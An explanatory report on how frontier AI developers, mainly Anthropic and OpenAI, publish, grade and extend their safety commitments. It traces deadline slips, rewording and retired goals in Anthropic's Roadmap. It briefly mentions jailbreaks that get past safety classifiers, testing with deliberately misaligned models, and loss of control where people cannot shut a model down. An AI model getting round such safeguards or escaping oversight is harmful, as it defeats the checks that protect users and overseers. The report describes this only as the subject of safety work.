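# How AI developers report progress on safety commitments and extend deadlines

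## What is a safety commitment, and what does reporting progress on one involve?

On May 5, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, moved the deadline for a security research target from May 15 to September 30. It recorded the change in a public log and explained that it had decided to put the resources into another security goal first.

A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will take or avoid a stated action to reduce risk. The commitments discussed here come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and mostly concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Many of these companies collect their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards each level of risk requires. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2023,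 and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve such frameworks. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Reporting progress means telling the public what the developer has done about a commitment and whether that amounts to keeping it. Usually the company that made the commitment reports and grades its own progress, so the account is a self-report. Readers of a self-report need the original date, the first one the developer published for the target, because they can't detect a delay from a page that shows only the current date. The slip is the time between the original date and the date of delivery, or the newly promised date. Anthropic's May 5 decision implied a slip of 138 days. A target is retired if the developer withdraws it without claiming to have fully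 achieved it.

### Dated targets, conditional commitments and recurring reports

A dated target is a safety result that a developer aims to achieve by a set day. Anthropic keeps its dated targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, and moves old ones to an archive called *Previous goals*. One goal listed there, set in February 2026, was to choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects by April 1. After that date, anyone could ask whether Anthropic had done so.

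A conditional commitment takes effect when a specified event occurs, so it has no fixed deadline. For example, in passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, "High" means that the model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. To check such a commitment, an outsider has to know whether a model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI makes both judgements. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier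 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Some safety commitments require a developer to report at set intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risks from its models and the safeguards in place. The report must also cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals that Anthropic failed to meet. It is easy to check whether a report appeared on time, and even small lapses are noticeable. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and poorer testing.

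Some commitments combine a condition with a deadline. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days run from the company's own determination, outsiders cannot work out when the analysis is due unless Anthropic discloses that date.

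### What makes a target checkable

An outsider can check a target properly when the developer has put on record the intended result, the deadline, the test of completion, who will judge that test, and what happens if the target is missed.

Safety commitments can be vague or precise. In the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies made a vague promise to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments about risks. Anthropic set a precise goal in February 2026 for red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The goal was an internal method that would find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bounty program together. The program pays outsiders who find ways past Anthropic's classifiers, programs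 that screen exchanges with its models to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

| Part | White House: information sharing | Anthropic: internal red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Work toward" sharing information | A jailbreak-finding method that matches or exceeds the bounty participants |
| Date | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Test of completion | None | A report comparing internal findings with bounty findings |
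| Judge | None named | Anthropic |
| Consequence of a miss | None stated | Disclosure in a Risk Report |

A company that reports progress on information sharing may have sent a rival one email, or it may exchange incident reports with five rivals every week. The claim is true in both cases, and no evidence could show it to be false. The explanatory text under the commitment is somewhat more specific, since the companies also agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Anyone can look up whether a company belongs to a forum, but membership is little indication of how much information the members share.

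The red-teaming goal had a date and required a comparison with the bounty, so the public could have seen Anthropic miss it. Without the date, Anthropic could have described the work as under way indefinitely. If the goal had not required the comparison, its only standard would have been its title, "World-class internal red-teaming", a description any company can give its own work. When Anthropic claimed completion in October 2026, it had to support the claim with a comparison, and it gave results for 24 pairings of a bounty question with a version of the classifier. The test still left room for judgement, because Anthropic itself decided whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

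Some targets fall between these two wordings, with a firm date but a loosely defined result. For example, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 1, 2027. The headline goal doesn't specify how many items that requires. If the list had 20 items, some readers would accept 13 and others would want 17. The items may also differ greatly in difficulty.

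A stated consequence for missing a target affects how hard a company will try to meet it, though it does little to help a reader check the target. Anthropic says in its RSP that the Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" and that it will publicly grade its progress on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites the company's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly". The penalty is therefore reputational, and it works only if outsiders notice the miss and care about it.

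Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks often qualified serious steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and the researchers conclude that this makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure only what the documents contain, so a company's practice may be better or worse. The study predates Anthropic's Roadmap.

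Loose wording gives companies discretion, which Stelling and colleagues grant may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled, because a precise promise may commit a company to the wrong measure. But they calculate that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve would score 51%, so firmer wording than most companies use already exists. Some of this wording comes from companies outside the leading group, which hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

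### From voluntary promises to the first legal duties

The White House announced its set of eight commitments on July 21, 2023. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments ranged from red-teaming to marking AI-generated images and sound, and none had a due date. The companies intended them to stay in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. The closest thing to a reporting duty was a promise to publish a report on the safety evaluations and limitations of each significant new model, so the timing of reports depended on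 the companies' release schedules.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Conditional commitments like this became common. By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined contained conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

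The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Others joined later, and in February 2025 the UK government added new names to the official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

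The Seoul text contains a dated target. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. (METR's list of December 2025 still lacked several signatories.) The full wording, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies' approach must include. In substance, a company should:

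- assess the risks of its models across their whole life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this, and assign roles and resources for it;
- be open with the public about implementation, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

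In the same text, each company also promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. How much this restricts a company depends on its thresholds, which it sets itself with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They also reserved the right to withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

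The signatories expected their approaches to change as the science developed, and the text allows this if a company is open about the change and gives its reasons in a public update. A company that explains itself can therefore weaken its approach and still comply. The text sets no deadline for the update, which could come before the change takes effect or months afterwards.

Of the five parts of a checkable target, the promise to publish a framework has a result and a date. The numbered paragraphs are a rough test of completion, although a thin document could touch on each of them. The text names no judge and sets no consequence for missing the target. Supporters knew the promise was voluntary and largely agreed on its limits. In the UK government's announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual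 companies were doing enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

Stelling and colleagues record that by December 2025 two jurisdictions had written safety frameworks into their rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must supply one to the EU's AI Office. In California, at least, a company can now be fined for breaking its own promises.

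Anthropic rewrote its RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026. These rules had taken shape by then, but Anthropic (2026) still called the policy voluntary. The new version introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated targets, and the Risk Reports, which give the company a regular occasion to account for them.

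## How do AI developers set safety targets and publish their progress?

Anthropic lists its dated targets on one web page, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and revises the page when goals fall due or change. Anthropic sorts the goals under four subjects:

- security, which means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models;
- safeguards against dangerous use of the models, whether by customers or inside the company;
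- alignment, which means that the models do not cause harm of their own accord and behave in line with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of the character and principles it wants them to have;
- policy, which covers proposals to governments for managing AI risks across the industry.

After the revision of October 19, 2026, the page had five dated goals.

| Goal | Subject | Target date |
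|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer | Policy | December 15, 2026 |
| Build a system that investigates attempts at misuse with little or no human involvement | Safeguards | January 1, 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats | Cross-cutting | January 1, 2027 |
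| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | Policy | January 15, 2027 |
| Achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements | Security | July 1, 2027 |

Alignment had no dated goal, because Anthropic had retired the only one and was still considering what to aim for next.

Outsiders can check the two policy goals because each results in a public document. The other three goals change how Anthropic works internally, so outsiders depend on the company's account. The goal on the pace of development is also hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or its reasons for not making one.

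Anthropic connects the goals to a forecast that its systems could plausibly, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. If the forecast is right, a six-month delay could mean that the models are ready before the safeguards they need. The deadline for the broad security goal is already some months after the earliest date in the forecast.

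### Stated confidence levels

When Anthropic set its first goals in February 2026, it also said how confident it was of achieving some of them. It was "highly confident" that by April 1 it would finish an internal report on data retention, meaning how long it keeps records of customers' use, and start its first ambitious security research projects. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal because it had a technical path in mind but could not predict how the research would go. For the alignment goal, it had high confidence in its assessments of how Claude tends to behave, except for the parts that relied on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It had moderate confidence in those parts, and in keeping the public Constitution up to date and checking training data against it.

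Stated confidence levels help readers interpret missed goals. A company that misses a goal it was highly confident of meeting has probably misjudged its own capacity. An honest forecaster should expect to miss some moderate-confidence goals, and a company that never misses one might be choosing easy targets.

But Anthropic did not define the levels with numbers. If "moderate" means a 60% chance, Anthropic would miss about four such goals in ten on average, and if it means 80%, about two in ten. There are too few goals for anyone to tell from the results which percentage Anthropic meant. Anthropic also did not always give a level. The archived wording of the security research goal has none for the new deadlines that Anthropic set on April 2 and May 5.

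### The change log and the archive

Anthropic records changes in a numbered log at the top of the Roadmap. It made twelve entries between April 2 and October 19, 2026, five of them on October 19. Each entry gives the date, the goal and what changed, usually with a reason. The entries include completed goals, a moved deadline, new goals, a retired goal, a reworded promise and a corrected typo.

In early June, a typing error in Anthropic's list of current goals put one deadline at September 15, although the company's log entry of May 5 had set it at September 30. Anthropic corrected the list on July 29 and explained in the log that the deadline had always been September 30. Without the log, someone who had copied the earlier date might have counted the 15-day change as a second extension.

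Anthropic keeps the old wordings of its goals in the archive, *Previous goals*. It moves a goal there after completing or "meaningfully" modifying it, and lists when it set each version, the target date at the time and the current status. Readers can therefore find a goal's original date even after several revisions. The security research goal, for example, has three versions, from February 19, April 2 and May 5.

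Changes to a commitment's wording can matter as much as changes to its dates. In February, Anthropic committed to updating the public copy of Claude's Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On July 10, it changed the commitment so that the 90 days start when a model trained on the updated text is deployed, inside or outside the company. Suppose Anthropic revised the Constitution internally on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on April 1. The public copy would be due on April 1 under the February wording and on June 30 under the July wording. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, and its staff may always have understood the commitment that way. In this example, though, the change gives the company three more months, which readers can work out only because the archive has both versions.

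The system has some gaps. Anthropic sets no deadline for logging an event, and the entry's date may differ from the event's. For example, it completed the red-teaming goal on October 6 and logged it on October 19. Anthropic promises in its RSP to keep past Roadmaps available, but the archive holds individual goals, not whole copies of the page. Text outside the goals has no such history and can become outdated. After the October revision, Anthropic's list of achievements expected by early 2027 still included measures for upholding Claude's Constitution, the goal it had just retired.

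### Redactions and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic removes some passages from the public version of the Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees receive the full text.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the Trust elected a majority of the board. It did so to make directors answer to someone besides investors, since the public bears some of the risk from AI but has no contract with the company through which to object.

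By October 2026, the Trust could appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its members then included former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The Trust influences the company through the directors it chooses. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the papers Anthropic filed for its planned sale of shares to the public.

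The Trust's independence also has limits. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect their successors. Under the founding design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Because these groups receive the full text, people who did not write it can check whether the public version is misleading. An employee who knows that a project has stalled can compare that with the log. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Missing a goal is not a breach, because the goals are not binding, but failing to report the miss would be, because reporting on the Roadmap is part of the company's work under the policy.

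### Why Anthropic publishes its goals

One of Anthropic's two reasons for publishing the Roadmap is that a public goal is a "forcing function", which pushes an organisation to do work it would otherwise put off. Many of the goals need different departments to coordinate, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work may require sacrifices and conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. For example, a security team that needs engineers from a product team has a better case if the company has publicly promised the result by a certain date.

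As evidence, Anthropic says that its RSP had this effect in the past, and cites its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The precedent is only partly comparable because, when Anthropic developed those protections, its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so unfinished work could have delayed a product. Missing a Roadmap date doesn't delay a product, so the company has to rely on its staff and managers caring about the public record.

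Anthropic's other reason for publishing its goals is to share its thinking. It hopes other developers will take ideas from them and publish goals of their own, and it wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading.

One of the two reasons can apply without the other. In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to set a new dated goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would move the work forward well enough. That may be true, but outsiders can't follow an internal process. Anthropic promised to publish its thinking on the subject but didn't say when.

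The company also promises to "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious only because it can't carry them out. It can still change them for other reasons, such as a better understanding of how to reduce a risk. Outsiders will find this promise hard to check, because being unable to meet a goal can look much like changing priorities. If a team of ten has enough work for fifteen, its managers can say that it couldn't finish a project or that they chose to put another one first, and both may be true. A stronger promise would have covered any weakening of a goal that didn't improve control of the risk.

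*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary, objects more broadly that the whole design rests on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents of the policy and the Roadmap at any time. It still counts the Roadmap and the Risk Reports among the soft commitments that seem to matter most. Anthropic is indeed free to change its goals, but while it maintains the log and archive, it cannot easily weaken a goal unnoticed, so readers have to take less on trust.

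### Who decides that a goal is complete

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its goals. In the log, it writes that "we consider" a document to fulfil one goal, "we judge" that its findings meet the test for another, and "we believe" it broadly achieved a third. It names no outside judge. The RSP makes a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out and interpreting the policy, but its chapter on the Roadmap does not specify who signs off a goal. The board and the Trust receive the full text but have no stated role in grading the results.

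This matters less for a goal like publishing a proposal by December 15, because readers can look for the proposal. It matters more when the goal is to "comprehensively" understand what happens inside the company's own systems, since whoever decides what counts as comprehensive largely decides whether the company has met it.

### Risk Reports

The Roadmap covers work that Anthropic plans to do. A Risk Report describes the dangers of Anthropic's existing models, the safeguards in place and whether the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first Risk Report appeared in February 2026. The RSP requires one every three to six months, regardless of product launches, whereas Anthropic publishes system cards about individual models when it releases them.

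Each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must assess every model it has publicly released by that date, along with internal models it has found to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, it must present evidence about what the models can do, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also say where its practices, including safeguards, have departed from those described in the previous report.

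The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, and the board and the Trust receive it afterwards. The board and the Trust must also approve it if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The RSP sometimes also requires outside experts to review the report. No similar approval procedure applies to the claim that a Roadmap goal is complete.

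Anthropic must cover missed Roadmap goals in its next Risk Report, which loosely limits how long it can go without reporting a miss. If it published a report on December 15 and missed a goal on January 1, the next report could come as late as June 15.

The rules for Risk Reports have changed as well. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, and by July 8 the company had revised it four times. Version 3.0 required reports to cover all models that were public at the time of publication, without the 30-day allowance added later. It also called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on a draft, but version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic seek comprehensive internal feedback. All staff with regular clearance were originally supposed to see the unredacted report. Now at least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with minimal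 redactions.

Some of the revisions made the reports more open. Anthropic must now acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. It promises less for the Roadmap, which has only a general note about redactions.

### What OpenAI and other developers publish

OpenAI mostly publishes conditional commitments and descriptions of its procedures. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 15, 2025. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without that standard, outsiders have no firm test of whether OpenAI has finished the work a threshold requires.

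In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents use different labels for similar levels of danger, so anyone following OpenAI's commitments has to match them up. In biology and chemistry, for example, "High" capability in the Preparedness Framework corresponds to "Tier 2" in the newer document.

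The chapters on assessing and mitigating risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describe several plans for future work but give no dates for them. OpenAI says it will continue to develop its analysis of nuclear and radiological threats. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation, such as the use of AI in influence operations, exploratory and open to substantial change. Most of its tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are also exploratory. A page like Anthropic's Roadmap could list each of these as a goal with a deadline. Because the plans have no deadlines, OpenAI could make rapid progress or none for two years without contradicting the text.

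Companies may have a good reason to leave the dates out. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to measure manipulation, and a company might meet an early deadline with a poor test. Anthropic's confidence levels are one answer to this problem, because they let a developer publish a date while admitting that it may miss it.

OpenAI also keeps a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Successive versions would be a useful record of progress if the public could read them, but the framework's passage on justifications commits OpenAI only to writing them.

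OpenAI publishes some of its reports in response to events. It published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said these developments had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. A post like this can be more informative than a scheduled report because it deals with a problem while it is fresh. However, OpenAI chooses when to write one, so readers cannot assume that nothing happened in a month without a post.

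Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all had safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR published its comparison of them. The commitments in a framework usually depend on what the company's models can do, so even a detailed framework can omit dates for future safety work. Annual reports, such as Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 reports on responsible AI, mainly describe work already done. METR compared matters such as thresholds and conditions for halting work, but its comparison does not establish whether each company sets dated safety targets or preserves their old wordings. If no delays are recorded at one of these companies, that is therefore not evidence that its safety work is on time.

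The documents of Anthropic and OpenAI allow a closer comparison.

| Document | Dates | Test of completion | Record of changes | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Five goals, due from December 15, 2026 to July 1, 2027 | Differs by goal; Anthropic judges the result | Numbered log, usually with reasons | Archive of past goals with their original dates |
| Anthropic: RSP and Risk Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months | List of required contents; two executives approve each report | Changelog in the RSP, going back to 2023 | Earlier RSP versions, including 3.0, available separately |
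| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Conditions tied to capability levels | Sufficient safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | Version number and date of last update | Earlier version available as a separate document when version 2 appeared |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | None in the chapters on assessing and mitigating risk | Remaining risk at an acceptable level, as judged by OpenAI | A chapter on how OpenAI updates and approves the framework | None before the first edition of May 2026 |

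## What happened to Anthropic's safety targets when they fell due?

Anthropic set eight dated goals on February 19, 2026, and four of them had fallen due by late November. The company reported meeting three of those four and retired the other. It also finished a fifth goal early, and the remaining three were still open.

The archive confirms the February 19 date for five of the goals. It doesn't include the three open goals, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the outside commentary on the first version of the Roadmap, lists them with the same deadlines they have now.

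Anthropic added two follow-up targets for each of two original goals, bringing the total to twelve. On November 24, the newest entries in its log were still from October 19, and the record was as follows.

| Target | Original date | Revisions | Reported outcome | Date of report | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | None; two follow-ups | Completed | April 2 | One day at most |
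| Follow-up: list the components of a highly secure research environment, with a first analysis of costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | New date of September 30 | "Broadly achieved" | October 19 | 138 days |
| Follow-up: build a prototype of "provable inference" | September 30, 2026 | New name, "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved" in full | October 19 | None |
| Complete an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Completed March 29; no new goal | April 2 and May 5 | None (3 days early) |
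| Share ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risks globally | July 1, 2026 | None; two follow-ups | Completed with a framework of June 10 | July 8 | None (21 days early) |
| Follow-up: publish a proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None | Open | – | – |
| Follow-up: publish a framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | None | Open | – | – |
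| Keep Claude's Constitution up to date, check training data against it and assess the models' alignment | October 1, 2026 | New trigger for the 90-day update rule | Retired | October 19 | No new date |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bounty participants together | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6 | October 19 | None (87 days early) |
| Investigate misuse with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | – | – |
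| Keep central records of critical AI development and search them with AI | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | – | – |
| Achieve a strong majority of listed security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two more areas on the list | Open | – | – |

### The first two deadlines

Two goals were due on April 1. Both were first steps, and Anthropic had been highly confident it would complete them. On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had achieved both.

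One goal was to start security research projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots", and to set further goals and timelines for each. In February, Anthropic listed seven candidates, including a vetting program for staff in high-risk roles. It chose one of them, a mock-up of a highly secure research environment, and added a project that was not on the list. Its log entry about both projects is dated April 2, a day after the deadline. Anthropic may still have met the deadline, because it wrote only that it had completed the goal "by April 2nd".

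The other goal concerned data retention. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which reassures them that sensitive information is safe, but extending it to everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. The company wanted better principles for deciding which customers get which arrangement, and for keeping zero-retention use safe as its models improve. It promised to write a comprehensive internal report and, within six weeks of finishing it, either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't.

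Anthropic finished the report on March 29, three days early. On May 5, still within the six weeks, it announced that it would not set a new goal. It therefore met the goal's detailed terms on time. But in the summary at the top of the goal, Anthropic had promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on its analysis, without mentioning that it might decide not to. Someone who had read only the summary would have expected another dated target.

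Work on data retention therefore continued without a public deadline. Anthropic said in May that it had started a major project to improve its practices for certain future models, but by November 24 its log had no further entry on it. The completed goal shows that a report exists, but outsiders can't read it, so they don't know what it recommends or whether Anthropic has acted on it.

### The secure-environment project

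Anthropic thinks the world's best-resourced attackers may target it at some point. The secure-environment project was meant to explore how the company would do its main work under extreme security, and how much productivity it would lose. The company planned to simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and physical security to match, all on a very small scale. Phase 1 covered only the planning, which meant listing the components needed and doing a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

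On April 2, Anthropic set a May 15 deadline for Phase 1, allowing 43 days for the work. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, it announced an extension to September 30, which raised the total to 181 days. Until July 29, Anthropic's list had a typo that gave the new date as September 15, so a reader relying on it would have calculated a delay of 123 days instead of 138.

Anthropic said it had put its broad security goal first because faster progress there would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had left it doubtful that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still planned to finish Phase 1 to reach a better-informed view.

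In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had inventoried the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It had also built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work".

Whether this meets the goal depends on which part of the wording a reader applies. Phase 1 called for an inventory and an analysis, so Anthropic did not have to build any physical controls by September 30. But the whole project was supposed to include physical controls, and Anthropic did not report whether its inventory covers them. It also did not mention a finished analysis of timelines, though it had explored the systems that would take longest to change. Its working prototype, however, went beyond the inventory and analysis that Phase 1 required.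 The phrase "substantive components" lets the company decide which of these differences matter.

The work may also have changed Anthropic's mind about isolation. By October, it planned to deploy inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future". This aim is narrower than isolating its research, but more hopeful than its position in May.

It is harder to tell whether the delay helped. In May, Anthropic expected to make significant progress on the broad security goal within a few months. Its October log entry on that goal reports two additions to the list, the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, but no progress on the existing items. Readers also can't compare the old and new lists in the archive, which had no earlier version of this goal on November 23.

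The other research project, provable inference, had a September 30 deadline from the start. Anthropic wanted a reliable way to prove which model weights had produced an output. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an attacker who altered them could make the model serve other purposes. In October, Anthropic reported a prototype that ran on its production systems. It had also started signing all its internal token traffic, the text fragments its models process, through which it found one harmless fault.

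Anthropic now calls the technique "inference verification" because it thinks the old name, "provable inference", suggests too narrow an approach. The target was a prototype by September 30, and Anthropic says it had one. However, in April it promised a technique that works "reliably, provably", and it now aims for "high assurance". Without a technical description, outsiders can't tell whether the new standard is weaker.

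### The policy framework

The policy goal was due on July 1. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, three weeks early. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the publication the same day. Anthropic wrote in its log on July 8 that it considered the framework to fulfil the goal, so someone who read only the log might conclude that it was a week late.

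Anthropic's proposed framework (2026) would legally require large AI developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. It also describes several ways a government could block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

The February goal called for "ambitious" proposals, and Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The goal also called for proposals to manage AI risks "globally". The framework matches that part less closely because Anthropic wrote it primarily for the US federal government, though it says many of the principles apply more widely and encourages other governments to adapt them.

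In February, Anthropic had also said that the right approach was a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that rise with the risk. It thought the rules for the most advanced models might have to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. The framework describes in detail what governments should do in the near term, but doesn't cover the later stages. In an essay released with it, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares present models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but argues against going further than the evidence supports.

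A strict reader could call this a partial success, but the result is public, so readers can compare it with the goal and judge for themselves.

Anthropic said on July 8 that it planned to set a new policy goal. It set two on October 19, so the Roadmap had no current policy goal for 103 days. The June framework deals with the deployment of dangerous systems, but Anthropic says governments may also need to influence how fast companies develop AI. One of the two new goals addresses this limit.

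### The goal for Claude's Constitution

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* on January 21, 2026, about a month before setting a goal for upholding it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. An outdated public copy would therefore mislead people about what Anthropic trains its models to do.

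The goal was due on October 1. Anthropic retired it on October 19 and reported on its main parts.

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Ran the check at first, then stopped running it routinely |
| Use interpretability in assessing the models' alignment | Evidence from interpretability features in all recent system cards |
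| Thoroughly test its arguments that the models are aligned | Tested them with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended |

Anthropic disclosed both shortfalls and did not claim to have achieved the whole goal. But it gave no new date for the missing work, so the length of the delay can't be calculated. Any average of the Roadmap's delays would have to leave this goal out and would look better because of that omission.

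Anthropic judged the first part of the goal by the July wording of its 90-day rule. Outsiders can see only the public Constitution, not the internal versions, so they can't tell whether Anthropic would also have met the February rule, which counted the 90 days from internal updates. The July rule is the only part of the goal that Anthropic explicitly promised to continue.

Anthropic stopped the routine data check because it found nothing that other reviews had not already caught. That is a sensible reason to stop if the other reviews are good, but the check could also have caught problems if those reviews later failed. Anthropic recently repeated the check on a sample of training data, and it flagged nothing. How much that result shows depends on the sample size, which Anthropic's log does not give. If one training item in 1,000 conflicted with the Constitution, a check of 1,000 random items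 would miss the problem about 37% of the time, even if it recognised every conflict in the sample.

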